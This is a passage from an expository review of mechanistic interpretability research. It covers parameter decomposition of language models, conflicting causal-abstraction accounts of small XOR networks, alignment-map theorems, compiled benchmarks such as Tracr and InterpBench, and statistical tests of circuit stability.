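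The method learns components that add up to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the k highest-ranked ones, and trains them to reproduce the output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks with a small error. But each component takes as much memory as the entire network, the user has to guess k, and gradients often give poor estimates of the effect of ablating a component.

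Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by using much smaller units and testing them with random ablations. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which we will call pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A piece takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

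A matrix has many exact splits of this kind, so the method needs a way to choose. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) might only ever receive inputs that are multiples of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). We could split it into its two columns, with u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 0) for one piece and u = (1, 2) and v = (0, 1) for the other. Every input would need both pieces. Or we could use u = (1.5, 1.5) with v = (1, 1), and u = (0.5, −0.5) with v = (1, −1). These pieces also add up to the matrix, but each input needs only one of them, because its dot product with the other piece's v is zero.

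The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in the original toy networks and in two harder ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy transformer with induction heads and to one layer of GPT-2 Small. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to decompose all the layers of a small language model.

### Four demands on the pieces

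The adversarial method trains the pieces to meet four demands:

- they add up to the original weights
- each input needs as few of them as possible
- any set that includes the needed pieces is enough to reproduce the model's output on that input
- each piece is as simple as possible

(A remainder for each matrix makes the first demand hold exactly, and the method always treats it as unneeded.)

The third demand rules out a trivial solution. Without it, we could invent a component for each training input that produces that input's correct output by itself, then add one more component to make up the difference from the real weights. The components would add up correctly, and each input would need only one, but they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This fails the third demand because adding components that belong to other inputs would make the output wrong. The demand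 also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components suffices for one input and another set for a second input, the two sets together should work for both.

To enforce this demand, a separate network predicts each piece's importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may take any strength. Training requires the output to stay close to the original.

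The stochastic method picks r at random. The adversarial method also searches for the values of r that do the most damage, which makes it a harder test to pass. For example, suppose an input appears not to need 100 of the pieces. Half raise a logit by 0.1 and half lower it by 0.1, so their effects cancel. Scaling each piece by a random amount typically changes the logit by about 0.3, but an adversary can lower it by 5 by removing only the pieces that raise it.

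### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, so the decomposition covers 28 million of the parameters. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

The table shows the model's prediction error with different pieces in place. The last column shows how much of the original training it took to reach the same error.

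| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss rises when the "unneeded" pieces are missing, so they contribute something. The adversary can do much more damage. The divergence between the two models' predictions, which would be 0 if they were identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The decomposition therefore meets the third demand only against a weak adversary.

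#### One job in several heads

Most pieces of the attention matrices span all six heads of a layer. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are active on almost every token. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, especially the previous one. One head is the most obvious "previous-token head", with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this behaviour.

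The same query piece also pairs with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This pair directs attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences, again in several heads. So a single job is spread across several heads, and the previous-token head has at least two jobs.

The pieces also make it possible to split a head's attention scores. Let x be the normalised stream at the position that is attending and x′ the stream at the position that might receive attention. With R for the rotation by which this model encodes distance, the score is

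score = sum over query pieces c and key pieces c′ of (x · v_c)(u_c · R u_c′)(v_c′ · x′)

where each u is restricted to the part that belongs to the head. The sum for BERT takes attention weights as given, but this formula attributes each score to pairs of pieces. As in D-RASP, the softmax still makes each pair's effect depend on the others.

#### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set that still predicts "her". When they tested each set only by removing all the other pieces, six pieces were enough, and these formed two clear paths.

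The first path starts at "princess". Two feed-forward pieces in the first layer respond to the word, and one of them is also active on female names and text about women. In the last layer, one attention piece picks up this information and a second writes it at "lost". Removing the second attention piece from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The second path starts at "lost", where two feed-forward pieces in the third layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

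The six pieces can produce "her", but they aren't a complete explanation because they can't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else. On their own, they raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, and with the other pieces at random strengths, it is 0.969. But an adversary that controls the other pieces can push it below 0.0005.

When Bushnaq and colleagues required the set to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 pieces. The probability under attack was then 0.443, still below the original. They don't claim to understand all 150 pieces. They suspect that many circuits in the literature have the same problem, because researchers usually find circuits without using an adversary.

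#### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four feed-forward blocks at once. Under three ways of counting active units, their pieces increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of units. But this comparison favours their method, because it trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer. The advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders did worse than the pieces when both were tested on a different objective from the one used in training.

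The difference in feature splitting was clearer. As the number of available pieces rose from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. This supports the view that the pieces reflect the network rather than how many are available, but so far the comparison covers only one language model.

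#### Editing one piece

If a piece has a known role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a feed-forward piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its output vector with one that strongly favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

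Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The hand edit may be useful when examples are scarce, but they acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, a task with a few pieces that do almost nothing else.

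### Does a sum of weights avoid the earlier objections?

Parameter decomposition still produces a sum, but of weights instead of activations, which avoids some of the earlier problems. The pieces are the same for every input, whereas the terms of BERT's sum change with each sentence. After an ablation, the model recomputes its attention weights and normalisation scales, so the test doesn't rely on frozen values. Any matrix can be split exactly in many ways, even in an untrained network, but the other three demands give a reason to prefer some of these splits.

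The main objection remains because the demands concern pieces that an input doesn't need and don't limit how the needed pieces affect each other. In network P, almost every input needs both A and B, and B multiplies A's output. A decomposition could meet all four demands equally well in P and Q.

The language model contains both weak and strong dependences. On the prompt "< u , v", it gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. This falls to 0.158 without one feed-forward piece, 0.243 without another, and 0.046 without both. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22, so the two effects are almost additive. But on the same prompt, attention in the second layer brings in information about the open bracket, which seems to help activate the third layer's search for an opening bracket, a dependence of the kind in P.

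Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about their attribution graphs. A graph records how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so you can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Their first measurements suggest that pieces interact more simply inside feed-forward blocks than they might have. They suspect this is a by-product of training, because many pieces can't easily be removable if many of them interact. They consider the evidence far from definitive.

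They are also unsure how to define a simple piece. In some decompositions, a single rank-one piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its dot product with the input was positive and another when it was negative. They added a penalty that favors splitting such pieces, but don't claim it is the best choice. More generally, the number of weights used on an input is only a proxy for the length of the computation's description.

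How strong the adversary should be is another open question. If it is too weak, explanations of single inputs may not combine into an explanation of the model. If it is too strong, it can exploit many tiny effects, as in the example with 100 pieces, and rule out descriptions that are accurate for almost every purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people would realistically want to perform.

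A reader raised a different concern in the discussion of *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the LessWrong post that announced the work. The reader understood the method to rely on each piece mattering for only a small subset of tokens. A respondent answered that the method found the previous-token pieces even though they are active almost everywhere, but conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. When every input needs every circuit, requiring few pieces gives no reason to prefer one split over another.

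## Can incompatible accounts of the computation pass the same test?

For very small networks, researchers can find out whether incompatible accounts pass the same test by checking every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

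The first of two searches starts from the network. It lists every circuit that gives all the right answers when run by itself, then labels each circuit's neurons with logic gates that fit their activations. The second starts from a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that can represent its intermediate steps. An assignment of steps to neurons counts as perfect, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, if swapping those neurons' values between inputs always has the effect that the formula predicts.

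In one network, 85 circuits worked, with an average of 536 labellings each. The second search found 159 perfect placements for just two formulas. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, but only up to about four gates.

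### Two readings of one neuron

Many of these accounts may be the same account in different words. Méloux and colleagues list some of the results for a second XOR network in enough detail to check this. In one of its circuits, the first neuron has three levels of activation. Labeling each level 0 or 1 requires a threshold, which can go in either of the two gaps between levels.

| Inputs | Activation | Label with threshold −0.003 | Label with threshold 0.321 |
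|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | High | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes NAND ("not both") with the lower threshold and NOR ("neither") with the higher one. The second neuron has the same pattern, so we can give it whichever label the first one doesn't have. XOR is 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so both labellings give a correct formula.

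These two accounts conflict. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 0, so both neurons are high and the answer is 0. We replace the first neuron's value with the middle value it takes on inputs 1 and 0. If the neuron computes NAND, its label is still 1 and the answer stays 0. If it computes NOR, its label drops to 0 and the answer becomes 1. The circuit can give only one of these answers, but the first search doesn't include such a swap.

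The second search does, and it is much stricter. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four matched this network, in a total of 12 placements. Two of the four are "NAND and OR" and "neither AND nor NOR", which use the same neurons with opposite labels. Calling a neuron's high value 0 instead of 1 doesn't change any prediction, so both formulas describe the same process.

The formula "NAND and OR" also has two placements, and these do conflict. Both put NAND in the second neuron, but one puts OR in the first neuron and the other puts it in the third. Each placement correctly predicts every swap of a single neuron. To see what happens when we swap two, take the values of the first and second neurons from input 1, 0 and the value of the third from input 0, 0. There are two ways to reach this state:

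- Start from 1, 0 and swap only the third neuron. The account with OR in the third neuron predicts 0. This is a single swap, so its perfect score means that the network does answer 0.
- Start from 0, 0 and swap the first two neurons. The account with OR in the first neuron predicts 1, which is wrong.

The same argument, with the roles of the first and third neurons swapped, refutes the other account. Both accounts score perfectly on the test, but each is wrong about an intervention that the test left out.

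Having several accounts is harmless if they agree about every intervention they all describe. Méloux and colleagues count harmless cases and real conflicts together, so we can't tell from their totals how many there are of each.

### Larger networks

Nobody can list every account of a large network, but some evidence suggests the problem isn't limited to toy examples. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied language models from three families. For each question, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for the answer. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

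### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the XOR network, each variable had its own neurons. An alignment map can instead recombine the neurons before a swap and convert the result back afterwards. We mentioned earlier that Sutter and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can
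- every layer keeps different inputs distinct
- from every layer, some state leads to each possible answer
- the network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding.

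Matching network P to network Q's algorithm shows how the proof works. Both compute x₁ + x₁x₂, where the inputs are positive whole numbers. In P, part B multiplies A's output by x₂, but in Q's algorithm the product doesn't depend on v₁, the variable that A represents. After A has run, P's state consists of A's output and x₂, so it is (2, 3) on the input 2, 3 and (1, 1) on the input 1, 1.

The map gives every state that can occur its own code number and writes that number in both coordinates, so each coordinate identifies the whole input. If the codes for our two states are 17 and 42, the states map to (17, 17) and (42, 42). The first coordinate will stand for v₁.

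Swapping v₁ from the second run into the first gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which state the map converts it back to. We can decode from 42 that v₁ should be 1, and from 17 that the original input was 2, 3. Q's algorithm would therefore output 1 + 2 · 3 = 7. To match this, we let the map convert (42, 17) to (1.75, 3). B then computes 1.75 · 3 = 5.25, and P outputs 1.75 + 5.25 = 7. If we had replaced A's output with 1 instead, P would have output 1 + 1 · 3 = 4.

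P passes the test for an algorithm it doesn't run because the map computes the right answer and then selects a state that produces it. The third condition ensures that such states exist, and there are enough of them that the map never has to use one twice. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

### Random language models that pass

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity, from rotations and reflections to reversible neural networks with several layers. They measured the maps' accuracy on examples held out from training.

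The first experiments used small networks for deciding whether two comparisons agree. Linear maps worked well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the separate comparisons there. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

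The next experiment used the indirect object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, randomly initialized models of every size matched this algorithm perfectly before training. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them at the end of training, though less accurately than at the start. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map is trained to make the network give the algorithm's answers after a swap, so the map can learn to supply an ability that the network lacks.

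One algorithm for the comparison task failed with every type of map. It copies the first item into a variable and does everything else in a single step, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. Further tests suggested that the network did encode the item but that the map was too small to use it.

### What a linear map assumes

The proof fails if the map must be linear. A linear map applies the same rule to every combination, so it can't assign a convenient state to each unusual one. In our example, no linear map can match P to Q's algorithm at the layer we used.

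The largest Pythia model begins to learn the indirect object task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map was almost perfect throughout training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This makes the linear map seem like the better tool, and Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

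The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, the test can reject an algorithm that the network runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation, but most searches have used linear methods, which could easily miss one.

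*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should disclose such assumptions whenever they make causal claims. Readers would then know that a result depends on the assumption of linear storage, but not whether that assumption is true.

### Can a stricter test choose between the accounts?

#### Simpler maps

We could allow non-linear maps and limit their complexity, but it is unclear where to set the limit. Researchers have long argued about how complex a probe may be, and Sutter and colleagues say the question remains unsettled.

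Comparing how complex a map the trained and random models need may be more useful than setting a fixed limit on complexity. Maps with only one or two layers eventually reached perfect accuracy as the 410-million-parameter model trained, whereas the random model needed a more complex map. This drop in required complexity is evidence that training made the variable easier to use, even if no single score shows that the model runs the algorithm.

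Simpler maps would not resolve any of the XOR conflicts, though. The maps in those accounts only apply thresholds to single neurons, so they are already about as simple as they can be.

#### Unseen inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that every such network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation has to do more, because we usually want to predict what a system will do in new situations.

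They illustrate the difference with the comparison task. Suppose a circuit stores whether the first pair matches and also stores the final answer, which it computes directly from all four items. Comparing these two stored values reveals whether the second pair matches, so a change of variables makes the circuit fit the algorithm with two separate comparisons. But the circuit never uses its stored first comparison to compute the answer. To imitate a change to that variable, we have to replace the function that computes the answer instead of overwriting a stored value. A child who actually used the two-comparison algorithm on shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows, if the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. The circuit's fit to the algorithm gives us little reason to expect that the circuit would also handle shapes and arrows.

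Sutter and colleagues report a result that supports this reply: accuracy on the indirect object task was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. But the random models also got their perfect scores on held-out examples, so ordinary held-out data wasn't enough to expose them. The theorem guarantees a map that works on every possible input, including inputs outside the training data. Testing on new inputs still helps because researchers have to learn the map from limited data, and a map that relies on looking up answers is hard to learn that way.

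#### Shorter descriptions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which preferring shorter accounts leads to the wrong ones. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one with only B, but each omits a node that the network uses. The two circuits are equally short, and since the network treats A and B identically, no general preference can distinguish between them.

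Both circuits are also incomplete. With X = 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. If we also test the effect of setting each node, only the circuit with both nodes passes.

If we require exact agreement, a rejected account stays rejected when we add more interventions. In this example we know which interventions to add, but in a large network a second pathway may become active only on certain inputs, and finding such a pathway is an open problem.

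Short descriptions may still help predict untested behaviour. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compressible solutions, so a short algorithm that fits is a reasonable guess about how a network will generalise. But when two accounts disagree about an intervention we can perform, it makes more sense to perform the intervention than to count the steps in each account.

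#### Several accounts at once

Perhaps we don't need a single account. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Accounts can also differ only in how much detail they give, like the one-line algorithm for network P and the one with intermediate variables.

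This reply works for the formulas with opposite labels, but not for the two placements of OR, because each placement makes a false prediction. Someone who only wants to control the network with single swaps could use either placement safely. When the available tests can't distinguish between accounts, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. In the example with two copies, a researcher who had only observed the network's normal behaviour would report that either pathway is sufficient.

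### When do two networks share an interpretation?

If one network can have many accounts, comparing one account from each of two networks isn't very informative. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

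To approximate this, they make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether each network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or of the other network. They measure closeness by how well a linear function can turn one set of vectors into the other. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if this happens only about half the time, as it should when the networks share an interpretation.

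The first test of the method had a known answer. It used six programs written to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. Each program was used to make 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. Pairs of transformers from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs from different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs from a sorting program and a counting program.

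On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit shared by two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one shared by the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its ability to name parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the average score between two sorting programs. These two tasks seem unlikely to share more of an algorithm than two ways of sorting a list do.

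The method also has both of the earlier problems. First, it needs a circuit for each language model to determine which components it may change, and a model can have several working circuits. Second, it measures similarity with linear functions. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that some restriction on alignment maps is unavoidable.

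## What would a convincing test of computational structure have to show?

Two conflicting accounts of the XOR network got perfect scores because the test swapped only one neuron at a time. A convincing test must include cases where rival accounts predict different results, and we can only choose those cases once we know exactly what the claim is.

### Evidence that fits the claim

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers have spent decades working out what different experiments establish. It distinguishes five findings that are easy to confuse: that a network contains some information, that it uses the information, that a component is causally relevant to a behaviour, that the component plays a particular role, and that the roles are organised in a particular way.

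A probe can only show that information is present, as we saw with BERT; showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

An ablation can establish that a component is relevant, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to what the component does. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs the bird's singing, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that the brief silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. An ablation can also understate a component's role. Removing the name movers from GPT-2 Small barely reduces the model's performance, even though they normally supply almost its entire score.

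To establish a component's role, researchers have to say what operation it performs and predict what changing its output should and shouldn't affect. If a head's job is to copy the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", replacing its output with the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt should turn "Rome" into "Paris", and the model should still predict a city.

Finding out how a computation is organised usually takes several interventions. Before a delayed movement, neurons on both sides of a mouse's brain show activity that predicts the movement. This activity soon recovered when experimenters briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. So each side can sustain the plan and help restore the other, which the experimenters could not have learned by silencing only one side.

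Computational disentanglement is a claim about how computation is organised. Much of the evidence offered for it, such as a successful probe or a large effect from ablating one head, concerns whether information is present or a component is relevant. Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence each kind of claim needs, so tests with controls still have to establish that.

### Networks with a known answer

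Methods are hard to judge on ordinary language models because nobody knows the models' true structure. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by compiling RASP programs into model weights, so their structure is known.

One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first gives each token a 1 if it is an "x" and a 0 otherwise, then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

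1. It draws a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited.
3. It turns each operation into a component. Operations on single positions become feed-forward blocks, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.
4. It assigns the components to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
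5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that subspace throughout the network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the example, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. A feed-forward block reads the token and writes the mark, and an attention head reads the marks and writes their average. The example has no layer normalisation, so changing one variable does not rescale the others.

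Most weights in such a network are zero, which makes it very different from a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained transformers to carry out known circuits. Their benchmark has 86 of these models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

They assign each operation in the program to a component of the new transformer. During training, they swap values between inputs in both the program and the transformer, and penalise any difference in the results. This isn't enough by itself, and they describe a network that should compute 3x + 2 using one of its three nodes. It gives the right answers, and the chosen node responds correctly to every swap, but the other two nodes also affect the output. So they also swap values in components with no assigned operation, and penalise any change in the answer.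 Training continues until both kinds of swap give the required result on every validation example.

Even when the circuit is known, which components appear to matter depends somewhat on the ablation method. When Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's output with its average, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, others mattered too. They say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

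On the benchmark, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, found the circuits clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. In earlier comparisons, on circuits that people had identified by hand, the two had performed about equally well. But subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and these were unusually small in the benchmark's models, possibly because training continued until the swaps were perfect. Its poor result may therefore be weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary models.

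#### What the benchmark leaves out

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench repository. Ninety-nine showed no interactions, so a method that ignores interactions could score perfectly on those. Parts may interact more in the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained, but the training discourages self-repair, because a backup that restored the old answer after a swap would make the transformer disagree with the program. These transformers are also very small, and each performs only one task.

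A better benchmark would include networks whose parts interact by known amounts. It could contain pairs like P and Q, which produce the same terms but differ in what depends on what, as well as networks with backups and shared normalisation scales. Some networks should have no separable parts, to test whether a method finds structure where there is none. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting several circuits into each model and assigning variables to subspaces instead of whole heads. One starting point is the work of Lindner and colleagues, who train a matrix that compresses a compiled network's stream into fewer dimensions, so that some variables have to share directions.

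More recent benchmarks mostly don't test how a model's computation is organised. Barez and colleagues list three from 2025. MIB has standard tasks for finding circuits and causal variables, AxBench tests whether a method can steer a model towards a concept, and SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a model's activations. All three include tests of what happens after an intervention, but a method can steer a model well without revealing how the model's parts depend on each other. Sun and Toneva's 2026 test comes closer, because it distinguishes programs that sort from programs that count. They used Gupta and colleagues' training technique to make the 600 transformers in the test.

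### Comparison with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to test circuits statistically. They examined two circuits that Tracr had compiled and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The strictest tests check three properties:

- equivalence: the circuit alone should score higher than the full model on roughly half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%)
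- independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's
- minimality: every connection should matter more than an irrelevant one

To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
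| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures on minimality are large. About half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and 20% of those in the indirect object circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful to the model. The passes on the equivalence and independence tests need some caution, because a circuit passes if the data don't reveal a flaw, and flaws are easier to miss with too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real flaw.

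They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a much easier test. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary. The choice of random circuits matters, though. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from the rest of the model, but this no longer held for the documentation circuit when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model.

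Random components should match the chosen ones in layer as well as number, because removing some layers does much more damage than removing others. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking that the damage is specific to the target behaviour. They divide the effect on the target by the total effect on the target and several control behaviours. An effect of 2 on the target and 0.5 on each of four controls gives 2/(2 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.5.

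Anyone who fits a probe or an alignment map also needs an untrained network for comparison, since flexible maps can match random networks perfectly.

### Other ablations and other prompts

Shi and colleagues replaced values with those from a changed prompt and found that, on both the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, partly because it can reflect quirks of the dataset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the same pattern in their own experiment to interaction between the circuit and the other heads. A result that depends on how values are replaced may therefore still contain information about the model, but we can't describe it as a fixed property of the circuit.

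Some results do hold when the ablation method changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between the first four feed-forward blocks in the Greater-Than task twice, once replacing the blocks' outputs with average outputs and once with outputs from a changed prompt. The interaction between the blocks of layers 1 and 2 was 0.216 with the first method and 0.194 with the second. The interactions for all six pairs of blocks had the same sign under both methods.

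The choice of prompts can also hide interactions. In a 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that patching attention heads in either direction gave almost the same effects, and they assumed there was no interaction. Their two prompts differed by only one pronoun. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 XL, where the prompts differ more, the rank correlation between the effects in the two directions is 0.10.

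Distant prompts also have a disadvantage, because they change many things at once, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered. It makes sense to use both close and distant prompts, and to intervene on several parts together as well as one at a time, to reveal any parts that act as backups for others.

### Finding the same circuit twice

Researchers usually find a circuit using a sample of prompts, and a different sample could produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this by drawing 100 new datasets with replacement from an original one and searching for a circuit using each. They also varied the wording of the prompts, the size of the change between paired inputs, and the search settings. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

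The circuits changed under nearly all of these variations. In GPT-2 Small, a connection's importance differed a lot from one prompt to the next, even when calculated exactly. Faster approximations added more noise, and choosing a circuit from the scores made the differences larger. If a circuit consists of the 100 highest-scoring connections, and the 100th and 101st have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the data can swap them. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

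*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that a better formula can remove some of this instability. A leading method moves gradually from one prompt to the other, averages the slope of the answer with respect to a connection along the way, and multiplies the average by the connection's total change. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each small change in the connection by the slope at that point and add up the products.

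Suppose t goes from 0 to 1 as we move between the prompts. One connection carries t² and adds the square of that value to the answer. Another carries t and adds 0.8t. Patching the first changes the answer by 1, and patching the second changes it by 0.8. The older formula gives scores of 0.67 and 0.8, which rank the connections in the wrong order, while the new one gives 1 and 0.8. When Wu and colleagues searched for circuits in four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the new formula's circuits overlapped at least as much as the older formula's.

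Rewording a task's prompts can also change the circuit found for it. In GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Wu and colleagues found that circuits depended on the template in all three tasks they examined. They doubt that a task has a single circuit, since people can phrase it in countless ways. Training models to be sparse did not clearly help.

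Different connections can still implement the same algorithm. In Huang and colleagues' decompiled models, various arrangements of submodules ran the same program. A more direct test would develop an account of the computation from one template and check whether it predicts the effects of interventions on another.

Some apparent instability is also harmless. The usual faithfulness score divides the change in the circuit's output between two prompts by the change in the model's output. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the score is 5 instead of the ideal 1, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues argue that most extremely bad scores on single prompts arise in roughly this way.

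### A test of one claim

A test of the claim that attention and feed-forward blocks do separate jobs in a model needs to name two jobs that either kind of block could do. Otherwise the claim can hardly fail, because only attention can move information between positions.

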